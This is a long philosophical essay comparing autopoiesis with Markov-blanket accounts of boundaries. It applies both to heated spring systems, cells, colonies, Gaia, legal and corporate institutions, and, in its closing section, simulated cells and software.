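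In another commentary, Wanja Wiese replies that most philosophical arguments based on the principle depend on interpreting internal states as probabilities of external ones, not on Markov blankets, and that the philosophers who make them openly add further assumptions. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the principle can't derive the boundary between a system and its environment without strong metaphysical assumptions. Giving up that derivation may do little harm to a theory of mind, but a theory of boundaries depends on it.

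### When energy flows through the row

In the row of masses, the precision matrix has a zero wherever there is no spring, so the pattern of statistical independence exactly matches the pattern of springs. Friston's 2013 method relies on a match like this, because it finds the blanket by tracing which particles influence which. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) showed that different papers define a blanket in ways that are not equivalent. It also showed that key steps in the argument from blankets to inference need unstated assumptions, and gave counterexamples to the original result.

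Heating one end of the row shows how the match can fail. Suppose the masses sit in a thick liquid, so that inertia doesn't matter, and the liquid around the left mass is twice as hot as the rest. The springs stay the same, but heat now flows steadily along the row. If *K* is the matrix of springs, *T* has the three temperatures 2, 1 and 1 on its diagonal, and friction is 1, the covariances Σ settle where

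*K*Σ + Σ*K* = 2*T*.

Solving this gives a covariance of 0.3125 between the outer masses, about 0.696 between the left and middle, and about 0.554 between the middle and right. The variance of the middle mass is 1.125. Once we know the middle position, the covariance of the outer masses is

0.3125 − (0.696 × 0.554)/1.125 ≈ −0.03.

This is no longer zero, so the middle mass is not a blanket, even though it is still the only thing connecting the outer two. The heated row is the more lifelike case, because energy flows through every living thing.

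In their commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Biehl explain the general problem, which is that the inside and outside can share past causes that the blanket's present state does not record. Suppose a friend gives you a phone number on a piece of paper, and you memorize it and put the paper in a box. The number is now in your head and in the box, but nothing you currently sense or do contains it. They suggest replacing the present sensory and active states with their whole history. Your senses once carried the number, so under mild assumptions this history separates you from the paper.

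*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion by studying the simplest random systems that are out of equilibrium. In these systems, Markov blankets appear only when the organism and its environment affect each other with an unusual symmetry that we wouldn't expect in living things.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that many of these derivations are largely correct and that the usual version of the principle, which concerns probabilities of states, does not suit some simple systems. He conjectures that a version about whole paths through time would work better. *On Bayesian mechanics* offers a different defence, based on the *sparse coupling conjecture* that large random systems have blankets when each part interacts with few others. The paper reports that the conjecture holds approximately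 for a broad class of systems, and that the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as the system grows.

The defence is stronger if the blanket only has to hold approximately. In the heated row, knowing the middle position reduces the covariance from 0.31 to −0.03, which is close enough to zero for many purposes. But then someone has to decide how close is enough. Another drawback is that *On Bayesian mechanics* concludes that essentially all physical systems feature blankets. If so, having one can't distinguish a bacterium from the broth around it.

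### A boundary that keeps being replaced

In 2013 Friston wrote that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern among its molecules almost at once, but that the surface of a cell might have one because it changes slowly. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, replies that a cell is much more like a flame than Friston suggests. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire cell membrane in roughly four to ten minutes.

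Nave considers three ways of finding a blanket amid this turnover. If its variables are the states of particular molecules, the blanket is gone within minutes, while the organism lives on. If they describe roles, such as whatever molecule is now at a certain point on the membrane, the blanket may last. But defining those roles requires first identifying the organism's organization, and it isn't clear what the blanket then adds. The third option is to treat the blanket as a useful simplification. Nave thinks this is fine for a model of how an animal regulates its temperature, but not for a theory of life, because it leaves out that an organism, unlike the beam in the pendulum clock example, depends on its own activity to persist.

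The second option is better than Nave allows. Biologists can measure the concentration of a lipid at a point on a membrane without knowing how the cell is organized, and that concentration can stay steady while the molecules change. Turnover alone therefore doesn't rule out a blanket. Her third point is harder to answer, because something has to explain the steady concentration, and in a cell it stays steady because the metabolism keeps making the lipid. Nave expanded her case against the free energy principle into a book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025).

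*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) answers the objection about turnover with an algorithm that labels each small element of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or outside it. The labels can change from moment to moment, so a molecule can join the boundary and later leave it. The paper calls it a false impression that flames, travelling waves and living creatures can't have Markov blankets, and its test cases include a burning fuse and a simulated cell.

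This deals with Nave's first option and reverses Friston's verdict on flames. But changing labels show only that matter has passed through the boundary, not what made the boundary's new parts. The burning front on a fuse moves into powder that a factory put there, while a cell has to make its own lipids. An algorithm that tracks both equally well has found something they share, so it doesn't identify what makes the cell's boundary self-produced.

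Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying Down a Forking Path*, argue that supporters of the free energy principle have misread the theory of autopoiesis. They say these supporters confuse a Markov blanket with the process by which a closed network distinguishes itself from its surroundings, and neglect the difference between organization and structure. They see a deeper conflict over the role of history. The usual version of the principle assumes a steady state, with fixed probabilities over a fixed set of variables, whereas on the enactive view an organism's past can change which variables matter and which constraints act on them.

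Inside the chrysalis, most of a caterpillar's body breaks down, and a butterfly with different organs forms from the remains. Kirchhoff and colleagues, following the philosopher Andy Clark, describe this as a succession of Markov blankets belonging to one life cycle. That seems fair, but no single blanket lasts from start to finish, so something else has to make the caterpillar and the butterfly the same animal. An obvious candidate is that the processes in each stage produce the parts of the next. Path-based versions of the free energy principle no longer need a steady state, but they would still have to account for new parts, such as wings, that the caterpillar did not have.

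Since then the principle's supporters have widened its scope. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) presents it as a way to model any physical thing as if that thing were modelling its surroundings. *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter* (2025) says, in loose terms, that whatever persists in a world of short-range interactions has a boundary and is lifelike. Theorists of closure have moved in the other direction, as López-Díaz and Gershenson did in 2026 with their stricter conditions for agency. Increasingly, the first group seeks a general physics of things that last, while the second seeks a theory of what is special about organisms. They still conflict where the first group offers its results as an account of what distinguishes organisms.

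### The two accounts on the same cell

| | Self-produced boundary | Markov blanket |
|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | A network that makes its own parts, at some place in space | A set of variables, which need not have a location |
| Data that locate it | Experiments that stop a process and check what the system no longer makes | Measurements of how the variables vary together |
| Turnover of parts | Expected, since the network has to keep replacing them | Allowed if the variables follow roles or the labels can move |
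| False positives | Candle flames, if "production" is read loosely | Rows of masses, clock beams, Watt governors |

The antibiotic cerulenin stops *E. coli* from making fatty acids, which it needs for new membrane. A minute after a dose, the membrane still separates the cell's contents from the broth, so measurements of how the two vary together would probably look much as they did before, even though the cell has stopped producing its boundary. Biochemists can detect that production has stopped by feeding the bacteria radioactive acetate and checking whether it turns up in newly made lipids.

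A chemist could use the two methods in sequence. An algorithm that tracks moving blankets might pick out candidate boundaries that a person would miss in a film of an unfamiliar mixture of droplets. The chemist could then add labelled raw material and see which droplets build it into their own surfaces.

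## Are multicellular bodies, persons and colonies autopoietic units?

The outermost layer of human skin consists of dead cells. Deeper cells divide, and their offspring fill with tough protein as they move outwards, die, and flake off about a month later. The body therefore makes and replaces its own surface, much as a bacterium does. But every living skin cell also makes its own membrane, so the body may be a second self-producing unit made of smaller ones, or it may be just a group of cells that stay together.

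### When coupled cells form a unit

Maturana and Varela call two systems *coupled* if each one's behaviour depends on the other's and both keep their identity. Fusion doesn't count, because the original units disappear. In an embryo, for example, the cells that form a muscle fibre merge into one long cell with many nuclei.

Coupled cells can help one another without forming a larger autopoietic unit. If a group lasts only because each member maintains itself, the group's autopoiesis is incidental, and Maturana and Varela say an observer who treats the group as an autopoietic unit is mistaken. To qualify, a group must have relations of production that regenerate themselves and mark it off as a unit in some space. They add that the components it produces need not be its member cells, so bone mineral and blood plasma can count. A group that qualifies in physical space is itself alive.

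They call such a system *higher-order* if its autopoiesis involves the autopoiesis of the units that compose it, and they hold that multicellular life has reached the second order. They suggest that the eukaryotic cell (a cell with a nucleus) may have done so too. They mention third-order systems in the heading of their discussion but never describe one.

The human body produces red blood cells through a loop that no single cell could complete. A red cell has no nucleus, can't divide, and lasts about four months. The bone marrow makes roughly two million new ones a second. When oxygen runs low, cells in the kidney release a hormone that helps more of the marrow's young red cells survive and mature, and these carry oxygen to the marrow and the kidney.

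Neurons are a harder case. Most neurons in the human cortex last a lifetime, and each makes its own proteins. An adult body therefore doesn't regenerate these components if its components are cells. It does regenerate them if we count molecules instead, but then the body looks like one very large first-order system with many internal membranes. In their popular book *The Tree of Knowledge* (1987), Maturana and Varela were more cautious than before. They said that multicellular organisms have operational closure, but left open whether such organisms are autopoietic in the way that cells are.

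### Three organisms and a stricter criterion

Arnellos, Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2013), in *Autonomy as a property that characterizes organisms among other multicellular systems*, looked for the difference between an organism and a well-coordinated group of cells. They compared three cases in which genetically uniform cells divide the work:

| Organism | Cell types | What settles a cell's type |
|---|---|---|
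| *Nostoc punctiforme*, a chain of photosynthetic bacteria | Photosynthetic cells and nitrogen-fixing cells | A shortage of nitrogen and one inhibiting signal between cells |
| *Volvox carteri*, a ball of green algal cells | About 2,000 swimming cells and 16 reproductive cells | The size of the cell itself |
| *Strongylocentrotus purpuratus*, a sea urchin | Five main tissues in a three-day-old larva | Many signals between cells, some of which set off others |

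In *Nostoc*, the protein HetR promotes a cell's development into one that fixes nitrogen. HetR increases its own production and that of a second substance, PatS, which spreads to neighbouring cells and suppresses HetR there. About 8 per cent of the cells end up fixing nitrogen, at fairly regular intervals along the chain. These cells can no longer divide, and they give the other cells nitrogen compounds in exchange for the products of photosynthesis.

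A *Volvox* embryo divides 11 times, sometimes unequally. Cells less than 8 micrometres across when division ends become swimming cells, and larger ones become reproductive, even if all their contents would normally have gone to swimming cells.

Only the sea urchin meets the test set by Arnellos and colleagues, who require the group to produce a system of signals that regulates how its cells develop. The signals must be varied, help to generate one another, and be independent enough of each cell's basic metabolism to change without disrupting it. They compare these signals to the enzymes a single cell makes to control its chemistry.

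*Nostoc* fits Maturana and Varela's definition rather well. Its photosynthetic cells divide and can turn into nitrogen-fixing cells, the two types feed each other, and in filaments of this kind a continuous outer membrane surrounds the whole chain. If the chain breaks, both halves can keep growing, but this doesn't count against *Nostoc*, because Maturana and Varela treat simple fragmentation as a form of self-reproduction. *Volvox* fits less well. Its cells make the jelly that holds the ball together, but an adult can't replace a lost swimming cell, because its reproductive cells grow into new balls instead.

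The stricter criterion therefore measures how far a whole controls its parts rather than whether it makes them. Arnellos and Moreno (2015), in *Multicellular agency*, extend the comparison to bacterial swarms, plants and simple animals, and ask when an action belongs to the whole group.

### Ants and bees

An ant colony has no skin, but it makes its own members. In most species a queen lays eggs, workers feed her and the larvae, and the larvae grow into workers that replace those that die. In the early twentieth century the entomologist William Morton Wheeler concluded that colonies are organisms, because they stay together, persist, develop and in some species reproduce as wholes. Biologists who now call a colony a "superorganism" usually mean only that natural selection acts on it as a unit. In *Revising the Superorganism* (2019), Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno want to restore Wheeler's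 interest in how the colony works.

The prevailing explanation is self-organization, in which many local interactions produce an orderly whole without central control. In the ant genus *Pheidole*, soldiers give off a chemical that stops larvae from becoming soldiers. If many soldiers die, the inhibition weakens, more larvae become soldiers, and the proportion of soldiers recovers over a few generations of workers. Much like PatS in *Nostoc*, this single inhibiting signal sets the ratio of two types, so by the sea urchin's standard it would not be enough to make the colony an organism.

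Canciani and colleagues argue that honey bees have more than this. A worker bee first nurses the young, then builds the comb and processes nectar, and finally forages. Her hormones change as she does, and glands that made food for larvae start to make enzymes that turn nectar into honey. On their account, these bodily changes result from the colony's regulation of local interactions. Supporters of self-organization reply that a colony has no nervous system or other organ that could exercise such control. But an early sea urchin embryo has no such organ either, only cells that signal to one another, so the lack of one can't disqualify the bees.

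Colonies have more difficulty meeting the condition about space. Foraging bees may be several kilometres from the hive, and no surface encloses the colony. Many ants attack intruders that smell wrong, which separates members from outsiders but doesn't create a spatial boundary. Some army ants come closest to producing their own boundary. They have no permanent nest, and hundreds of thousands of workers link their legs to form a shelter around the queen and the brood, then separate when the colony moves on. An ant colony therefore meets the condition about production quite well but the condition about space only occasionally.

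### Lichens, microbes and Gaia

A lichen is a fungus living with algae or photosynthetic bacteria. The fungus forms most of the body, including a tough outer layer, and lives on sugars that its partners make. On dry rock, the partners usually could not survive outside the fungus, so the two sides keep each other alive, and together they make a boundary that encloses them both. In wet places, however, many of the algae can live alone. Whether a lichen is a single autopoietic unit may therefore depend on where it grows.

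Aphids and their *Buchnera* bacteria depend on each other more closely. The bacteria make several amino acids that aphids need and plant sap lacks. They live inside special cells in the insect and can no longer live anywhere else. Mice depend less on their gut microbes, since mice raised without any can survive on a suitable diet. By Di Paolo and Thompson's interference test, *Buchnera* are part of the aphid's closed network, while the mouse's gut microbes as a whole affect its health but aren't part of its network.

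The American biologist Lynn Margulis, who spent much of her career arguing that eukaryotic cells arose from partnerships among bacteria, also developed the Gaia hypothesis with the British scientist James Lovelock. It holds that living things and their surroundings together regulate conditions at the Earth's surface. *Margulis, Autopoiesis, Gaia* (Clarke, 2019) traces how Margulis came to describe Gaia as autopoietic, whereas Lovelock preferred "homeostatic". Margulis and her son Dorion Sagan wrote that the biosphere is autopoietic "in the sense that it maintains itself".

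Oxygen is good evidence for their view. Photosynthesis produced nearly all the oxygen in the air, animals and plants need it, and the ozone that forms from it shields life on land from ultraviolet light. If photosynthesis stopped, reactions with rocks and volcanic gases would use up the oxygen, so the atmosphere is precarious, though on a timescale of millions of years.

Gaia's lack of rivals and offspring doesn't count against its being autopoietic, because the definition of autopoiesis leaves out reproduction. Critics often object that without rivals or offspring, Gaia can't have been shaped by natural selection. Margulis agreed that it has neither, and for this reason said that Gaia is not an organism. Maturana and Varela would say that Gaia has a history but does not evolve, because it doesn't reproduce. They reject even the phrase "chemical evolution of the earth" for the same reason.

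The claim that Gaia produces its own boundary is harder to defend. Gravity holds the atmosphere in place and would do so on a lifeless Earth, as it does on Venus. The ozone layer depends on life, but it filters light and doesn't enclose anything. Life also existed in the oceans for more than a billion years before there was much ozone. "Maintains itself" is also weaker than "produces itself", since a homeostatic system can regulate temperature without making any of its parts.

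Maturana and Varela claimed that every autopoietic system in physical space is alive, so if Gaia is autopoietic, it must be alive too. Clarke avoids this conclusion by calling Gaia "metabiotic", meaning that it arises from living and nonliving things together and need not itself be alive. This description is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that physical autopoiesis is sufficient for life. It seems simpler to say that the biosphere contains closed networks of dependence and that physics sets its outer limit.

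### A unit that is also a part

A cell in a body makes itself and also does a job for the body, so an observer can describe it as allopoietic, like the bacteria in an insulin factory. But Maturana and Varela think the cells of a second-order system also become "necessarily subordinated" to maintaining the whole.

Programmed cell death shows how far a body can subordinate its cells. In a human embryo, the fingers are joined at first and separate when the cells between them die in response to signals from nearby tissue. Each dying cell uses its own enzymes to cut up its proteins and DNA, and other cells take up the remains. Many animal cells also die in a dish, even with plenty of food, if they don't receive the signals that other cells normally supply.

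The dying cell's enzymes are awkward for the claim that an autopoietic system subordinates all its changes to maintaining its own organization, because they break down that organization. The claim seems to hold better for free-living cells. A cell between the fingers still fits the definition of autopoiesis until it breaks down, since the definition requires the cell to produce itself but doesn't require every change to help it continue.

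Cancer shows the reverse. A tumour cell keeps dividing and often no longer responds to the signals that would kill it, but it makes its own parts as well as a healthy cell does. In 1951 doctors took cells from a cervical tumour in Henrietta Lacks, who died later that year, and descendants of those cells still grow in laboratories. The cells were evidently units all along, so "necessarily" was too strong a word for their subordination.

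A tumour is inside the body's spatial boundary, but that doesn't make it part of the body's network. The body supplies it with blood, and in most cases the tumour does nothing that the rest of the body needs. If membership requires dependence in both directions, the tumour is outside the network, like viral DNA in a bacterium.

We can use the theory to identify both a cell and a body as units and to trace which depends on which, but not to decide which should have priority when they conflict. A skin cell usually can't outlive the body, whereas the body loses skin cells all the time. But that only tells us about survival, and Lacks's cells are an exception even there. The death of a cell between the fingers is bad for the cell and good for the hand, and the definition of autopoiesis doesn't rank the two. A doctor who kills a tumour for the patient's sake needs a reason from outside the theory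 for putting the patient first.

The same problem arises within a person's life. In *Extended Life*, Di Paolo suggests that a habit can be a self-sustaining structure made up of patterns in the nervous system, the rest of the body and the surroundings. Such a habit can conflict with the needs of metabolism. Each cigarette, for example, helps to keep a smoking habit going while it damages the lungs. Di Paolo points out that a bad habit is never bad for itself, only for some other identity. He describes these identities as embedded in one another and gives no rule for deciding between them.

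### Pacemakers, dialysis and pregnancy

Di Paolo's rule for what belongs to an identity is closure together with precariousness. He thinks the image of an extended system suits both a blind man with a cane and insects that carry their air under water, but he leaves open how to distinguish a useful tool from an organ.

A pacemaker fails this test even if its owner would die without it. Its electrical pulses keep the heart beating, but the body does nothing to sustain them, just as a plant needs sunlight but does nothing to produce it. An ordinary pacemaker can keep sending pulses after its owner has died, until someone switches it off or the battery runs out.

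Engineers have tested a heartbeat-powered pacemaker in pigs. In an animal that depended on this device, the pacemaker would keep the heart beating and the heartbeat would power the pacemaker, so both would stop if either did. This satisfies Di Paolo's rule. But the animal's body would not make or repair the pacemaker, so the device would belong to a closed network without being a product of it. Closure of constraints would therefore exclude it.

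Whether dialysis counts as part of the patient depends more on how one describes the process. A patient whose kidneys have failed is typically connected to a machine that filters their blood for about four hours, three times a week. The machine would work as well for another patient, so it lies outside. The filtering of this patient's blood is different, because it keeps the patient alive and happens only if the patient is alive to come to the clinic. The blood in the tubing belongs to the patient, although it is outside the skin.

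In early pregnancy, the embryo releases a hormone that keeps part of the woman's ovary making progesterone. Progesterone maintains the lining of the womb, and the lining supports the embryo. Later the placenta, which grows mostly from the embryo's cells, makes enough progesterone itself. This closed and precarious loop runs through two organisms.

The woman's heart and lungs sustain the loop but don't depend on it. If belonging to one unit requires mutual dependence, the fetus is not part of the woman. But the same rule excludes her womb and its lining, since she could live without either. The rule helped to separate a bacterium from a virus, but it leaves out organs that serve reproduction and do nothing to keep their owner alive, a likely problem for a theory that treats reproduction as secondary.

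Separating the two bodies in space doesn't settle the matter either. Virgo regards the body as what keeps organisms distinct from one another, but the placenta joins two bodies and contains tissue from both. Some of the mixing can outlast the pregnancy. Di Paolo mentions nonidentical twins who acquired each other's blood cells in the womb and kept that cell line for life. The cells carry oxygen for their new body, which feeds them, so by the test of mutual dependence they belong to it regardless of their genes.

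### What a person is besides a body

After brain death, a body on a ventilator can sometimes keep healing wounds and making blood cells for weeks. Some brain-dead women have carried a fetus until doctors could deliver it. Much of the self-production that makes a body an autopoietic unit continues, even though the law in many countries treats the person as dead.

Conjoined twins raise the same difficulty about counting. Some pairs share a circulation and organs that neither twin could live without, so every part of the pair depends on every other part, and the two form one strongly connected network inside one skin. Yet everyone who meets them counts two people, with different thoughts and plans. The self-producing unit is the living body, and the number of such units need not equal the number of persons.

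Di Paolo would distinguish the person from the metabolizing body. He writes that he is, in a sense, a different agent when he swims than when he takes photographs, and that metabolism alone can't explain why these count as activities of a single self. He suggests that other people help unify the self by treating one body with many abilities as one person. This would explain how two people can share a body, since others talk to each of them separately.

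It also means that other people help draw a person's boundary. When someone with advanced dementia no longer recognizes her family, they still use her name, tell her stories about her past and keep their promises to her. Her cells maintain her skin, but her family now provides much of what maintains her as the person they know.

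## Can an institution be autopoietic?

The 1980 book that contains Maturana and Varela's essay also includes a disagreement about whether institutions are alive. The British management theorist Stafford Beer (not the Randall Beer who studied the glider) wrote the essay's preface. In the early 1970s he had designed a computer network to help Allende's government run Chile's nationalized industries. He claims in the preface that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic, including firms, schools, hospitals, government departments and whole countries. Since Maturana and Varela held that autopoiesis is sufficient for life, he concludes that institutions are alive, though he admits that this "certainly sounds odd".

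His reasons are that institutions survive, that the way they survive meets the criteria for autopoiesis, and that they can change their whole appearance and apparent purpose in the process. Nokia, for example, began in 1865 as a Finnish pulp mill and became famous for mobile phones. His case depends on the claim about the criteria, since a stone also survives and a river can also change its whole appearance. He says he once read the essay purely to check this claim at every point, but he reports only the result.

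Stafford Beer also concludes that governments don't remake a hospital by passing a new law. The hospital only adapts to the law, because every institution sits inside larger ones that resist change. This is often true, but it would also be true if institutions were merely homeostatic.

Maturana and Varela did not follow him. They had planned an appendix on the social and ethical implications of their theory, but Maturana recalls that they left it out because they never agreed on its contents.

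### Communications instead of people

A company doesn't make its own staff the way an ant colony makes its own ants, so anyone who thinks a company is autopoietic has to find something else that it produces. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann chose communications. Salem, in *Niklas Luhmann, Observing Systems and Social Critique*, quotes his view that society is "composed merely of communications", while people's bodies and conscious experiences belong to its environment. *Niklas Luhmann's Adoption of The Teory of Autopoietic Systems* (2005) explains that, in his account, social systems produce themselves by producing communications, much as minds do by producing thoughts.

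In *Extracts from Luhmann*, a communication combines information, utterance and understanding. Suppose a judge fines a driver £200. The information is that the penalty is £200 and not something else. The utterance is the judge's announcement. Understanding occurs when someone takes the announcement as a fine, even if they mishear the amount. If the judge speaks to an empty room, there is no communication because nobody understands the announcement.

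A communication is over as soon as it happens, so a social system lasts only if further communications follow. They don't have to agree with the earlier ones. A driver who appeals against a fine continues the legal system just as much as one who pays it. Luhmann thought that a system designed to produce consensus would soon come to an end.

For Luhmann, a court ruling is a component of the law because it belongs to a network of rulings that draw on one another. In 1932, for example, Britain's highest court considered the case of May Donoghue, who said she had found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The judges drew on earlier rulings and held that manufacturers owe a duty of care to the people who consume their products. Three years later, another court relied on that ruling when a man developed dermatitis from new woollen underwear, and judges in later cases have cited both.

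The judges assumed Donoghue's story was true in order to settle the legal question, and the case ended before anyone established whether there had been a snail. Whitaker (1995), in *The Observer #10*, reports that Luhmann distinguished the law's "normative closure" from its "cognitive openness". Courts take facts, or alleged facts, from outside the law, but only the law determines what is lawful. Overwijk, in *Autopoietic System*, calls the distinction between legal and illegal the law's "code", much as the economy works with the distinction between profitable and unprofitable.

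This gives the law a boundary of a sort, which has no location in space but separates communications that count as legal from those that don't. If a judge says over dinner that a manufacturer was negligent, her remark is ordinary conversation, but the same words in her judgment are part of a ruling. Earlier legal communications determine this difference, because they set up the court and gave her authority in it.

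Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist who edited a 1988 collection on the subject, divided the law's components into legal acts, rules, procedures and doctrine. He thought that law becomes autopoietic when these produce one another. In the snail case, a procedure led to a ruling, the ruling supported a rule, scholars worked the rule into a general doctrine of negligence, and lawyers used the doctrine in the next procedure.

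Teubner thought that law could become autopoietic by degrees. Village elders who settle quarrels by custom, for instance, have rules but may have no doctrine or fixed procedure. Luhmann thought that a system can be more or less complex, but not more or less autopoietic, and Maturana and Varela held the same view about cells. Teubner's version fits legal history better, since English judges came to treat earlier rulings as binding only gradually.

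### Who produces a ruling?

Varela rejected attempts to treat human institutions as autopoietic. According to Whitaker, he found it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as the production of components, and thought that "instructions and linguistic agreement" better describe what holds a firm together. He also objected that social systems lack the kind of spatial boundary that a cell produces for itself. He left open whether institutions might still be organizationally closed, meaning that their processes depend on one another.

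In *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems*, the British systems theorist John Mingers (1995) wrote that the idea is tempting because clubs and businesses, like living things, keep their identity while their structure changes and their members come and go. But he doubted that communications can produce communications, because even if one remark prompts another, a person still has to make the second one. He used a separate category, "self-sustaining", for systems that are closed but don't produce themselves.

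*System Theory and Empirical Science* (2005) similarly objects that Luhmann never explains how communications come about and only refers back to the definition of autopoiesis. Luhmann partly conceded this, writing that the concept by itself has "no empirical explanatory value" and that everything else depends on which operations carry out autopoiesis.

Without the snail ruling, the judges in the underwear case could still have decided it, though perhaps differently. Without any earlier legal acts, nobody would have appointed them, and their opinion about underwear would have bound no one. Earlier law makes the judges' words count as a ruling, but the judges have to work out what to say and say it. In a bacterium, by contrast, the network makes the enzyme itself, which is an enzyme whether or not anyone accepts it as one.

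Bednarz, whom Whitaker discusses, defends Luhmann by arguing that Varela's objection confuses two domains. In Bednarz's view, how people reproduce is a question for biology, and a social theory should look for social components. Luhmann adds that no system contains all the causes of its own production. He considers a brain closed, for example, although it can't work without a supply of blood. He also denies that he is using a metaphor, because he takes autopoiesis to be a general concept that applies to cells, minds and communications.

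A judge's role in the law is more like an enzyme's role in a bacterium than like that of glucose, which the bacterium needs but has to get from outside. Luhmann's theory implies that judges are like glucose, but a judge takes part in many cases, affects how each one turns out, and emerges much the same. When she retires, the law needs another judge, whom it can appoint but can't make. Luhmann could answer that an appointment does turn a lawyer into a judge. The appointment does give her the office, but it doesn't supply the legal reasoning she brings to it.

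A later defence, *Can inter-human communications be modeled as "autopoietic"?* (2014), gives minds a larger part. It argues that autopoiesis can model the dynamics of expectations, and that consciousness and communication "penetrate each other". For example, a judge who expects an appeal writes her ruling for the judges who will hear it. Including minds seems to describe a court better than leaving them out. But the more minds contribute, the less reason there is to say that communications produce one another. Being able to model expectations this way also doesn't show that a court produces itself.

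### Maturana's society of living people

Maturana counts living people as the components of a social system. In his introduction to the 1980 book, he defines such a system as a group of living systems that interact through their own autopoiesis and so form a medium in which each of them lives. He does not call this medium autopoietic. Each person can belong to a family, a club and a nation at once, or leave any of them.

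Maturana concludes that someone who takes part in a group's activities, but whose self-production isn't essential to the group, is not a member and "is being used by the social system". If that person can't leave because their life depends on taking part, he says they are suffering social abuse. In another essay from 1980, which Whitaker quotes, Maturana says that a worker under capitalism works for the productive society without belonging to it.

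This is hard to apply, because wages buy food and so help keep the worker alive. Maturana presumably means that the factory doesn't depend on the worker's life in return. If a machine could replace him, the factory needs only his work. But then whether he counts as a member depends partly on what machines can do, and a new machine could end his membership without any change in how he lives or how his colleagues treat him.

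The German sociologist Peter Hejl also starts from individuals. He argues that social systems don't maintain themselves, because their members, not the systems themselves, produce new members. On his account, a social system is a group of living systems whose cognitive states have become partly alike and who interact with respect to those states. For example, the members of a chess club all know the rules and can play one another. This explains how a person can belong to several groups, since they share different ideas with different people. But two strangers who meet on a train and play chess would also count as a social system, so the definition does little to explain what makes a group last.

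### A bakery company

A company that runs a bakery is allopoietic as a physical system, because it makes bread and not ovens or bakers. It comes closest to producing its members when it trains them, since an apprentice may learn everything she knows about baking from the company.

An institution's offices and rules are more promising. Suppose the directors create the post of night manager. The post consists only of what people accept about who may give which orders, so a decision that the staff accept brings it into existence. The directors could make this decision because the shareholders appointed them under rules that the founders adopted. This fits Luhmann's view that an organization's elements are decisions, each of which leads to others. Varela could reply that accepted decisions are just what he meant by instructions and linguistic agreement. For offices and rules, Luhmann and Varela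 differ mostly over whether to call this "production".

They differ more over where the company ends. The bakery's walls don't mark the company's boundary, because the landlord owns them and the sales manager works from home. A man who shapes loaves there every night may work for an employment agency, and a shareholder may never have visited.

| Account | What is inside | Who or what maintains the limit |
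|---|---|---|
| Stafford Beer | The working institution as a whole | The institution, by adapting |
| Luhmann | Decisions that count as the company's | Further decisions that build on them |
| Varela, if the company is closed | Instructions and agreements that depend on one another | The people who give, follow and keep them |
| Maturana | People for whom working together is part of how they live | Those people, by how they treat one another |
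| Company law | One legal person, separate from its owners and staff | Registrars, courts and the directors who file its papers |

On Stafford Beer's account, the agency worker is probably part of the organization, though company law places him outside it. Luhmann holds that organizations consist of communications, so no person is part of one, but the worker's request for more flour may be. For Maturana, membership would depend on whether the others treat the worker as a partner or only use him, so he could be a member on one shift and not on the next.

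The legal answer can also differ from all the others. In Britain, the registrar can strike a company off the register if its directors stop filing its accounts. The company then no longer exists in law, and its property passes to the Crown. If the directors have ignored the warning letters, the bakers may know nothing about it. They arrive at four the next morning, follow the night manager's orders and bake the bread. The decisions and agreements that held the company together still do so, though probably not for long, because the bank will freeze the account and there will be no money for wages.

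A company can also exist only in law, and many registered companies have no staff, premises or business. Conversely, no law recognizes a smuggling ring as a unit, yet it can have ranks, rules and penalties for people who leave. Legal recognition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kind of closure Varela described, although an ordinary bakery couldn't easily keep going without it.

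If the directors apply within six years, the registrar can often restore a dissolved company, and the law then treats it as though it had never ceased to exist, whereas nobody can restore a dead bacterium. Luhmann (2006), in *System as Difference*, remarks that a theory of society can't account for death as biology can and has to presuppose continuity instead. This leaves open who decides what counts as continuing for a company. Nokia in its present form dates from 1967, when the mill company merged with a rubber company and a cable company. It traces its history to the mill, although Maturana and Varela would say that fusion ends the original units.

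An outsider can still be wrong about a company's limits. A researcher who lists the bakery's landlord as a director is mistaken, because nobody at the bakery treats the landlord as one. But the people at the bakery are observers too, and what they recognize helps make the company what it is. Varela allowed for this in 1979, writing that observers within an autonomous system can take part in specifying it. This makes a company different from a bacterium, whose membrane would go on holding its contents together even if everyone forgot about it. If everyone forgot about the company, the ovens and the bakers would still be there, but the job of night manager would no longer exist.

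## Can software or an AI system be autopoietic?

A running program keeps changing the charges in a computer's memory even if everyone has forgotten about it, whereas a job such as night manager exists only while people accept it. In this respect, software is more like a bacterium than a company is. Whether software could be autopoietic depends on which system one means. A simulated cell might produce itself in the simulated space where its parts exist. The program that runs the simulation is a physical process, so it would have to produce itself inside a real computer. A larger system of software, machines and the people who maintain them might produce itself even if the software alone does not.

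### Simulating a cell and making one

Maturana and Varela's definition requires a system's components to form a unit in the space where they exist, and that space need not be physical. Bianchini (2023), in *Autopoiesis of the artificial*, points to a passage in the 1974 paper that allows systems with different kinds of components to have the same organization, if those components have the required properties. Ono and Ikegami's simulated cells, which make both their walls and their catalysts, therefore have a good claim to be autopoietic on their own grid. They would not be alive by Maturana and Varela's standard, which requires autopoiesis in physical space.

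The simulated cell depends on rules that a programmer wrote, but this can't disqualify it from being autopoietic, because a bacterium also depends on laws of chemistry that it didn't make.

A better objection is that simulating something doesn't make it happen. The philosopher John Searle remarked in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, build on his work to argue that computation alone can't produce consciousness. Part of their argument also applies to boundaries, because they hold that the physical facts about a machine don't settle which of its states to count or where to draw the system's boundary. Describing the machine as a computation therefore depends partly on an observer.

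The simulated wall in the 1974 model surrounds the catalyst on the grid, but it encloses nothing in the computer's chip. Suppose a program stores the model's 15-by-15 grid row by row. Squares that touch side by side are then next to each other in memory, but a square and the one directly below it are 15 places apart. The places between them hold other squares, usually including some from outside the cell. The programmer could also store the squares in a shuffled order, with a list of where each one is, and the simulated cell would behave the same.

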